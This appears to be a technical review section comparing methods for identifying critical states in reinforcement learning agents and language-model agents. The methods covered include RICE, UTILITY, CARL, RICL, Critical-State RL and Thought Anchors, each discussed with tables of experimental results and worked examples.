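Restarting can help an agent even when the restart states don't come from an explanation. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) notes that collecting more experience from states an agent has already visited makes its policy updates less noisy. It also describes earlier work in which an agent did well at Montezuma's Revenge, a very hard Atari game, by restarting from states in one expert's play. A fair test of an explanation must therefore compare restarting from the states it identifies with restarting from randomly chosen ones.

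RICE includes this comparison. The last two columns of the table use the same mixture of starts and the same exploration bonus, and differ only in the choice of restart state. Higher numbers are better, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task | Before | Usual further training | Random restart states | Critical restart states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 (39) | 3,664 (21) |
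| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 (6) | 3,983 (3) |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 (0.42) | −2.66 (0.03) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 (1) | 2,139 (3) |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 (0.28) | 16.56 (0.63) |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 (2.34) | −20.02 (0.32) |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 (1.77) | 17.03 (1.65) |
| Malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 48.60 (7.60) | 57.53 (8.71) |

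Restarting from critical states gave the best average in all eight tasks, but its advantage over restarting from random states varied widely. In the four simulated-robot tasks (the first four rows), random states achieved 86% to 94% of the improvement that critical states did. In driving they achieved only 21%, and in network defence they made the agent worse. The lead of critical states is well outside the spread in mining, network defence and driving, but not in Hopper or malware.

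This is good evidence that the mask network finds useful places to practise in some tasks, but it doesn't quite show that those states decided the result. Critical states may cluster at particular times in an episode, and practising at those times could help regardless of which states the program picked. Drawing the random states from the same times would separate these explanations.

Improvement is also a poor measure of an explanation because it depends so much on the training method. Cheng and colleagues compared two training methods using critical states from the same mask network. StateMask's repair, which trains from those states alone, lowered the driving score from 10.30 to 7.62, whereas RICE raised it to 17.03. Because both methods used the same explanation, the change in score can't show whether that explanation was right.

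One of RICE's most convincing repairs changed the reward function instead of using restarts. The malware agent often compressed a file several times in a row and got a similar reward each time, yet the mask network gave only the first compression a high score. This mismatch and the poor results of ordinary further training led Cheng and colleagues to inspect the reward function. It compared each new version of the file with the original instead of the previous version, so repeating a useless action still earned a reward. They corrected this, tripled the intermediate rewards and trained a new agent, which succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the old rewards. They made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown, but the scores helped them find a fault that further training would not have fixed.

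### UTILITY: what the chosen action cost

A critical state may be one that the agent already handles perfectly, in which case further practice there is of little use. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering such states out in future work. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, look for the agent's mistakes directly. They assume access to recordings of the agent and to the environment, but not to the agent's policy or action values. Their method has four steps:

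1. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the recordings to a reward function under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal. It also produces a policy that imitates the agent.
2. A program runs the imitation many times and trains a network to estimate its action values under the true reward.
3. For each recorded state and action, the program computes the misleading level, l(s,a) = maxₐ′ Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a).
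4. It lists the pairs with the highest levels.

The robot with the two pairs of crates opens the full crate in the first pair and the empty one in the second, and its imitation does the same.

| Pair | Q, full crate | Q, empty crate | Robot opens | Best minus worst | Misleading level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0 | Full | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | Empty | 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

The best-minus-worst measure rates both decisions as equally important, while the misleading level picks out only the mistake. UTILITY trains models to compute a value gap, so it falls between trained explanation models and value-based measures.

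It also has weaknesses from both. The estimates come from running the imitation, so they are least reliable for actions it rarely takes, and the best action in a misplayed state is often one of these. The score is also calculated as if the agent will still make its later mistakes. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 4 and another leads to a second junction, where one passage holds a reward of 10. If the agent would take the wrong passage there and get nothing, the second door is worth 0 to it. It takes the first door, and the misleading level of that action is 4 − 4 = 0. The recordings then contain no mistake by this measure, even though a reward of 10 was available. Liu and Zhu prove that an agent with no misleading actions is optimal, but the proof has to include states like the second junction, which this agent never visits.

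UTILITY uses what it finds to penalise the agent for repeating misleading actions and to learn how to adjust the reward according to the difference between the true reward and the one inferred from the agent's behaviour. On a version of HalfCheetah that gives rewards only every 20 steps, the original agent scored 383, RICE scored 456 and the full UTILITY method scored 716. Most of the gain came from adjusting the reward, which scored 696 on its own, compared with 422 for penalties alone.

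Liu and Zhu state that penalties alone beat RICE and cite this as support for their explanation. But in their own results, penalties alone do no better than RICE in six of eight tasks, including all four with delayed rewards.

### Penalising important states

For a more direct comparison, Liu and Zhu used the same penalty method to discourage the agent either from visiting RICE's critical states or from taking the misleading actions. The table shows the average scores for the tasks with delayed rewards, with standard deviations in brackets.

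| Task | Original agent | RICE's critical states penalised | Misleading actions penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 (46) | 369 (19) | 422 (23) |
| Hopper | 193 (27) | 181 (12) | 210 (16) |
| Walker2d | 135 (21) | 140 (12) | 176 (15) |
| Ant | 68 (13) | 63 (4) | 75 (7) |

Penalising RICE's states lowered the average score in three of these tasks and in all four tasks with ordinary rewards. But each drop is smaller than the original agent's standard deviation, so the results do not firmly establish that the penalties harmed performance. The difference between the two kinds of penalty is clearer, since with delayed rewards it exceeds the standard deviation of each in every task.

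The robot has to pass the junction to reach its goal, and it chooses correctly there, so penalising visits to the junction would discourage it from taking the only successful route. Liu and Zhu expected RICE to do badly here because it does not try to explain why an agent falls short. The test shows that a state can be important without the agent making a mistake there, and that penalising such states can hurt performance. It does not show that RICE misidentified the important states.

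### Practising where the agent was wrong

Two 2026 studies restart agents according to their errors or failures, without using an explanation method. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, work with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself. They score a position by how badly the agent misjudged the rest of the game:

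R(sₜ) = average of (V(sᵢ) − z)² over the steps from t to the end

V(sᵢ) is the agent's evaluation of its chosen move at step i, and z is the final result. A position's score, called its regret, is high if the evaluation predicted a win and the agent lost, or the reverse. The program stores high-regret positions and starts about half of the training games from them.

Tsai and colleagues continued training an already strong agent for a small-board version of Go in three ways and measured its win rate against KataGo, a leading Go program. The win rate was 69.3% at the start, 70.2% after ordinary training, 69.2% with restarts from uniformly chosen past positions, and 78.2% with restarts from high-regret positions. Random restarts evidently do not always help, and the gain here came from choosing high-regret positions. In earlier experiments with new agents, uniform restarts helped at first, but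 the advantage faded. The researchers suggest that a new agent can learn from almost any position, while a strong agent's remaining weaknesses are rare.

They also report that the average regret of stored Go positions fell from 0.655 on entry to 0.296 on removal, which they interpret as the agent correcting its mistakes. The win rate is better evidence, because some of that fall would happen without any learning. The program stores positions that had unusually high regret in one game and discards those with the lowest regret.

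Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, found a less consistent benefit. A winning run in this card game can take several hundred decisions. Chen and Xie divided the game into 12 situations, such as the start of an act or a boss fight, and compared fresh starts, restarts spread evenly over the situations, and restarts concentrated where the agent lost. They trained two characters with each method, from three sets of initial weights.

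| Character | Fresh starts | Even restarts | Failure-driven restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regent | 6.97% | 6.97% | 10.55% |
| Silent | 5.57% | 5.21% | 5.60% |

These win rates are averages over 1,024 games per trained agent. For Regent, failure-driven restarts led to higher win rates than evenly spread restarts with all three sets of initial weights, by 2.44 to 4.39 percentage points. For Silent, they did better with some sets of initial weights and worse with others.

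Chen and Xie give an example in which loss counts correctly show where an agent fails most often, but not where practice would help most. Suppose a run has two stages, and the agent passes the first 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time, so it wins 30% of runs. It loses 40% of runs in the first stage and 30% in the second, so someone relying on loss counts would train it on the first. But raising the first stage's success rate by 10 points would bring the win rate to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, while the same gain in the second would bring it to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

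### Dangerous states need not be critical

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls a system's surroundings and learns to steer the system towards failure. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used this method on a DQN driving agent, with the search program controlling the eight nearest vehicles on a three-lane motorway. They wanted to find crashes that follow a lot of unsafe driving, so they needed a measure of how unsafe each moment was.

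They considered the gap between the best and average action values but saw two problems with it. Suppose the car follows another at a safe distance with vehicles on both sides. Keeping its speed is fine and most alternatives cause a crash, so the gap is large although nothing dangerous is happening. When a crash is imminent, every action leads to much the same result, so the gap is close to zero when the danger is greatest.

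Du and Driggs-Campbell instead asked people to label states as dangerous or not, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The network also estimates its uncertainty, and when its uncertainty is high, the search relies more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

To compare the signals, they measured how much of each crash trajectory broke a published set of mathematical rules for safe driving. The value gap produced only slightly more violations than the distance alone. With the network trained on human labels, the median share of unsafe states rose from 21% to 32% in one of two starting situations, and violations also increased in the other. Because the rules are independent of the human labels, this is a fairer test than counting the states people called dangerous.

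The value gap worked as intended here. A car that can no longer avoid a crash is like the robot that has already gone over the ledge, because no action can prevent the failure. Human labels are more useful for finding dangerous driving, but they don't identify the decision that led to the danger. To correct the driver, a developer would still have to work back to the last state in which another action could have prevented the crash.

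## How are critical steps found with language models and in language-model agents?

Research on critical steps involves language models in two ways. Some researchers show a language model a recording of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and ask which steps mattered. Others study agents that are themselves language models, such as programs that search the web to answer a question, and look for the few decisions that determine the outcome. In these agents, the language model's own probabilities are the policy.

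### Asking a language model to label the steps

Tan and colleagues take the observer approach in a method called ULTRA:

1. A program writes the trajectory out as text. In Pong, each time step lists the coordinates of the paddles and the ball. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it lists 11 numbers for the robot's position, angles and speeds.
2. A prompt describes the game and the agent's goal, and explains what makes a state critical.
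3. For each step, the language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) labels the state as critical or not, gives a corrected action if the agent's was wrong, and adds a reason.
4. Further prompts ask why the agent lost, then use the answers to give individual steps a reward between −1 and 1.
5. The agent trains further with the corrected actions, the new rewards or both.

Some of the labels only repeat what is in the prompt. The Pong prompt includes the example that the StateMask paper uses to explain critical steps, in which the agent's moves hardly matter while the ball is travelling towards the opponent. A language model that labels these steps uncritical is following the prompt, so the labels reveal nothing about the agent. The Hopper prompt also confuses importance with error. It describes an action with a large effect on future reward as incorrect and in need of correction, although that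 action may have kept the robot upright.

Tan and colleagues judged the labels by how much the agent improved. With both corrected actions and new rewards, the average return rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in Pong and from 3,572 to 3,987 in Hopper. Much of this gain may come from the language model's advice rather than its choice of states. Four of their results, with standard deviations in brackets, help separate these two effects.

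| Critical states chosen by | Extra reward during training | Pong | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask network (RICE) | Bonus for unfamiliar states | 0.30 (0.20) | 3,756 (69) |
| Language model | Bonus for unfamiliar states | 0.35 (0.20) | 3,789 (70) |
| Mask network | From the language model | 0.40 (0.10) | 3,802 (69) |
| Language model | From the language model | 0.50 (0.10) | 3,891 (71) |

With the bonus for unfamiliar states, the language model's choice of states led the mask network's by less than the spread between runs. With rewards from the language model, it led by about one standard deviation. This is weak evidence that the language model chooses better states, and it comes from training results rather than a fidelity test.

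### Does the reason describe the agent?

ULTRA's language model reasons mostly about the game. In Pong, it works out where the ball is heading and whether the paddle can get there in time. It receives the agent's actions but not the agent's action probabilities or action values, so it can only guess how the agent would have continued after a different move. Suppose two robots both take the correct passage at a junction, but only the first could have found its way back out of a dead end. The junction is much more critical for the second robot, but the two recordings are identical, so a language model has no basis for labelling them differently.

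An experiment in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same weakness. A small language model acts as the agent in a corridor with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The corridor is short enough to calculate the true advantage of every action, and two states stood out as critical. One is where the agent picks up the key. The other is an earlier state where it should head towards the key, which was critical because this particular agent tended to choose badly there. When the researchers gave a language model 1,000 trajectories and asked it to name the critical state in each, it identified only the key pick-up. They conclude that it overlooked the agent's policy, even though the policy was supplied.

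A language model's explanation can sound convincing even when it is doubtful, as in one example that Tan and colleagues publish. In a Pong step where the ball was moving away from the agent, the language model gave the agent's move a reward of −0.8 for taking the paddle further from the ball's likely return. According to an example in the prompt, such a step hardly matters. The recorded action was "move right", but the paddle's coordinates moved left. The language model explained this mismatch with a movement rule that is not in the published prompt, but a recording error would explain it equally well.

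In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested whether language models recite what they know about famous games instead of reading the trajectory. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain 44 failures in Lunar Lander, then repeated the test after removing the game's name and reversing the order of the numbers that describe each state. The explanations were as good or slightly better. This suggests the models did not need the name to give a good answer, though GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, and only one researcher checked the grades.

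A correct account of a crash may still miss the decision that caused it. The Lunar Lander prompt contained only the last 50 steps, so the language model could not have found a decisive mistake made earlier. The grading criteria cover accuracy, helpfulness and coherence, and none requires rerunning the agent with a different action.

Belouadah (2025) scores explanations separately for soundness (logical consistency) and fidelity (agreement with an analysis of which inputs influenced the agent). A sound explanation can still describe reasons the agent never had, and readers may not notice. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) found that 75.5% of participants preferred a language model's written summaries of agents to explanations based on demonstrations. As with StateMask's user study, this preference does not show that people understood the agent better. It is safest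 to treat a language model's labels as suggestions, which a developer can check by changing the agent's action at the flagged step.

### When the agent is a language model

For a language-model agent, the state is all the text so far, and an action is the next message, such as a search query. A program can often return to an earlier state and try other actions simply by cutting the transcript at that point and letting the model continue. This is harder if a tool has already changed something outside the transcript, for example by deleting a file.

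The next three methods, CARL, RICL and Critical-State RL, use critical states to train better agents. They are not designed to explain an agent to a person, and this affects which states qualify as critical.

### CARL: how much does one action change the reward?

*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by a weakness of GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times, compares the final rewards, and gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If an attempt fails, GRPO penalises a good search query along with the mistake that followed it.

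CARL defines the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when only the action in that state varies:

C(s) = std[R(s,a)], with a drawn from π(·|s)

To estimate it, a program samples several actions from the agent in state s. The agent then finishes each attempt by always choosing its most likely next word, so that later random choices do not affect the comparison.

Shen and colleagues measured how much the choice of action affected the reward in 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half of the states, changing the action had almost no effect. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If answers are scored as either right or wrong, between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions in those states led to the right answer. States before a search or a visit to a web page were more critical than states before the agent summarised what it had read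 or gave its answer.

Sampling in every state would be too expensive during training, so CARL uses the entropy of the agent's actions as a substitute. It samples N actions Y₁, …, Y_N and averages how improbable they were:

H(s) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(Yᵢ|s)

Each log-probability is averaged per token (a word or part of a word), so long messages do not automatically get higher scores. States with high criticality had higher entropy on average (p = 0.002). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that, ignoring ties, a random high-criticality state has higher entropy than a random low-criticality state about 71% of the time. Entropy is therefore helpful for directing training but unreliable for judging a single state. Entropy can also be high because the agent is choosing between two wordings of the same search, which will probably return the same pages.

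During training, CARL repeatedly returns to the states with the fewest sampled actions relative to their entropy and samples another action there. It credits each action with the resulting change in expected reward and updates the model only on states where it has sampled more than one action.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 59.2 after training with CARL and 57.4 after training with GRPO, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. CARL updated the model on 72% fewer actions than GRPO. In a version of the task with shorter attempts, CARL scored 58.4 and GRPO 57.0, but CARL scored only 56.2 when it branched at randomly chosen states. The gain therefore depends on which states CARL chooses. Shen and colleagues did not test a version that branches at the states with the highest measured criticality, so it is unclear how much using entropy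 as a substitute lowers the score.

### RICL: credit from hindsight

The method that gives *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* its name, RICL for short, compares the agent's probabilities before and after it receives advice:

1. The agent plays an episode.
2. For each step, a second language model reads what happened afterwards and writes feedback on the agent's decision.
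3. A program adds this feedback to the agent's prompt for the same state and recalculates the probability of each action.
4. The change in probability serves as the estimate of the action's advantage.

If π is the original policy and π′ the policy with feedback, the estimate is

A(s,a) ≈ β [log π′(a|s) − log π(a|s) + log Z(s)]

Here β sets the scale, and Z(s) is the same for all actions in a state. Suppose the agent in the corridor is equally likely to move left or right, and the feedback raises the probability of moving left to 80%. The log-probability of moving left rises by 0.47 and that of moving right falls by 0.92, so moving left gets more credit. RICL averages these estimates over several trajectories.

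The researchers prove that for any two such policies, some reward function exists under which the change in log-probability is an advantage. That function need not be the real one, so the proof holds even for misleading feedback. The estimates therefore still have to be tested against the real task. In the corridor test, RICL came as close to the true advantages with about 10 trajectories as ordinary averaging of returns did with about 1,000.

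The researchers score a state by how much the policy changes there, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π′ and π. They calculate the ground truth the same way, but with a policy improved according to the true advantages. RICL's scores peaked at both critical states, including the early one that the language model missed when asked directly. RICL probably succeeded there because it starts from the agent's own probabilities. The feedback changes these a lot when the agent hesitates but only a little when it already heads for the key, which keeps the score low.

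The evidence comes from one corridor of ten cells, and most language models have already learned that a key opens a door. A task in which hindsight is harder to interpret would be a stronger test. Agents trained on these estimates in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, also reached results similar to PPO's in at most a tenth as many steps. But in a separate experiment with handwritten feedback, training still worked when only 70% of the feedback was correct, so an agent can improve a good deal even if many of its step-by-step explanations are wrong.

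### Critical-State RL: critical for whom?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, define a critical state relative to two policies: the model they are about to train and a reference policy against which they measure possible improvement. They score each candidate step with a local reward, such as whether the model called the right tool soon afterwards. A state is critical if it meets three conditions:

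- The local reward captures everything about how the action affects the final result.
- At least one action has a higher expected local reward than the reference policy achieves on average, by a set margin.
- The expected local reward varies among the actions that the model actually takes.

If both policies come from the robot that always chooses correctly at the junction, the junction fails the second and third conditions, because no action would improve on the robot's choice and that choice never varies. The junction is therefore not critical under this definition, even though a wrong turn would ruin the episode.

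The third condition is hard to check because rewards also vary by chance. In one group of attempts, a tool was missing and the model correctly declined to act every time. The reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. A method based only on mixed results would have selected this step for training, although the attempts contained no difference in behaviour to learn from.

Chen and colleagues separate the two sources of variation by sampling twice. For each state, they sample eight actions and continue from each action four times. If m is the number of continuations per action, the estimate is

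action variance = variance between the action averages − (average variance within an action) / m

Suppose that two actions each succeed half the time, so the choice between them doesn't matter. With four continuations each, one action may by luck succeed once and the other three times. The averages are then 0.25 and 0.75, with a variance of 0.125. The variance within each action is 0.25, so the correction subtracts 0.25/4 = 0.0625 and leaves 0.0625. The correction removes only half of the false variance here, but over many states the errors average out to zero. This method splits the total variance as Karino and colleagues did, but weights each action by how often the model takes it.

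Chen and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. In missing-function tasks, the user asks for something before the necessary tool is available. The model should wait (the decision turn) and call the tool once it appears (the recovery turn). In missing-argument tasks, the tool is available, but the user supplies a necessary detail one turn later. They trained a Gemma 4 model separately on each turn of each task.

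| Task and trained turn | Action variance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing function, recovery | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing function, decision | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing argument, decision | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing argument, recovery | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both tasks, training helped more on the turn with the higher action variance. The missing-function result is strong, since the gain of 14.3 percentage points varied by only 1.5 points over four training runs. The missing-argument result is much weaker, because the two turns differ by 2.8 points, or about six of the 200 test items, and the figure for the recovery turn comes from a single run. With two turns per task, random guessing would pick the better turn in both tasks a quarter of the time.

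A larger variance did not predict a larger gain. The highest variance, 0.0361, came with a gain of only 3.8 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested which turn to choose, not what the numbers mean. For another model, Nemotron, they trained the decision turn of the missing-function task and gained 4.4 points, but they did not train the recovery turn for comparison.

### Low entropy or high entropy?

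Huang and colleagues call a state critical when the policy's entropy is low, while CARL looks for states where it is high. Both approaches can be reasonable. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, each with two passages that lead onward. At each junction, one passage contains a reward of 10 and the other is empty.

| Junction | Chance of taking the rewarded passage | Entropy | Best minus worst | Standard deviation of reward |
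|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 0.06 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Second | 50% | 0.69 | 10 | 5.0 |

The choice matters equally at both junctions. The low-entropy rule selects the first, where the robot is sure of its choice, and the high-entropy rule selects the second, where it is undecided. A passenger deciding whether to trust the robot would want to know about the first junction, because the robot is acting on a firm preference that a person can check. A developer choosing where to train the robot would prefer the second, because perfect behaviour there would add 5 to the average return, compared with only 0.1 at the first.

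The two rules also rest on different assumptions about why an agent varies its actions. Because Huang and colleagues rewarded randomness in training, high entropy should mean that the agent is indifferent. Shen and colleagues assume that a language model spreads its probability over several plausible options when it is uncertain which is best. Entropy alone does not show whether an agent is indifferent or uncertain. For example, a robot that picks at random between two equally good passages has an entropy of 0.69, the same as at the second junction, but its choice has no effect on the reward.

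Measuring the reward directly removes this ambiguity, but states still score higher when the agent's choice is unsettled. CARL's criticality and the action variance of Critical-State RL both depend on how often the agent takes each action. So does RICL's ground truth, which, when the improvement is small, is roughly proportional to the variance of the action values under the agent's policy. All three measures are zero in a state where the agent always takes the same action, even if the other actions would be disastrous.

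Confident mistakes are the worst problem for training. If the robot takes the empty passage at the first junction 99% of the time, the entropy is still 0.06 and the standard deviation 1.0, but correcting the mistake would now add 9.9 to the robot's return. The high-entropy rule misses this state, although the low-entropy rule flags it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that CARL can do worse than GRPO when the model is confidently wrong, and recommend teaching a weak model from examples first.

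An example from the CARL paper shows how this could happen. Two agents had to name the spouse of the singer Rosanne Cash. The agent trained with GRPO read that she had married Rodney Crowell in 1979, found no mention of another husband, and gave his name. The agent trained with CARL searched again and found that she had married John Leventhal in 1995. If an agent almost always answers at that point, its entropy is low, and CARL will rarely sample the extra search that would correct it. An outside model that proposes corrections, as in ULTRA, can suggest an action that the agent would almost never try.

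### Resampling the steps of a model's reasoning

Other researchers resample to explain a model. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) study language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and treat each sentence as a step. To measure a sentence's importance, they cut the reasoning just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that include the original sentence. The importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers.

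They applied this to 20 solutions of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences in which the model planned, or expressed doubt and turned back, were more important than those in which it calculated. The result was reversed when the researchers used a simpler method, interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer at once. With that method, the calculations caused the largest changes.

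Models trained on recordings have the same problem and may flag the passage instead of the junction. Similarly, a calculation can reveal an answer that an earlier plan had already made almost certain. Resampling credits the plan because the model usually reaches the same calculation again when it continues from the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues compared their scores with two measures based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. They present the results as consistent, but the average correlations were only about 0.2. Resampling also takes a lot of computation, since scoring every sentence in an average solution of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations. And if the model writes nearly the same sentence in 98 of 100 attempts, only two different continuations remain for comparison, so the steps the model repeats most consistently are the hardest to measure.

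Backups can also hide critical steps in a language model's reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model often writes a removed idea again a few sentences later, so removing it once may not change the answer, just as a robot that misses one key can pick up the second. The paper proposes measuring the effect of keeping the idea out of the entire reasoning.

Chen and colleagues describe a related method, Critical Step Optimization, for finding the mistake in a failed agent run. One model picks out suspicious steps, and an expert proposes a different action for each. The original agent then continues from the new action, which shows whether the change helps. This tests the step itself rather than how convincing the diagnosis sounds, but a successful continuation does not prove that changing another step couldn't also have saved the run.
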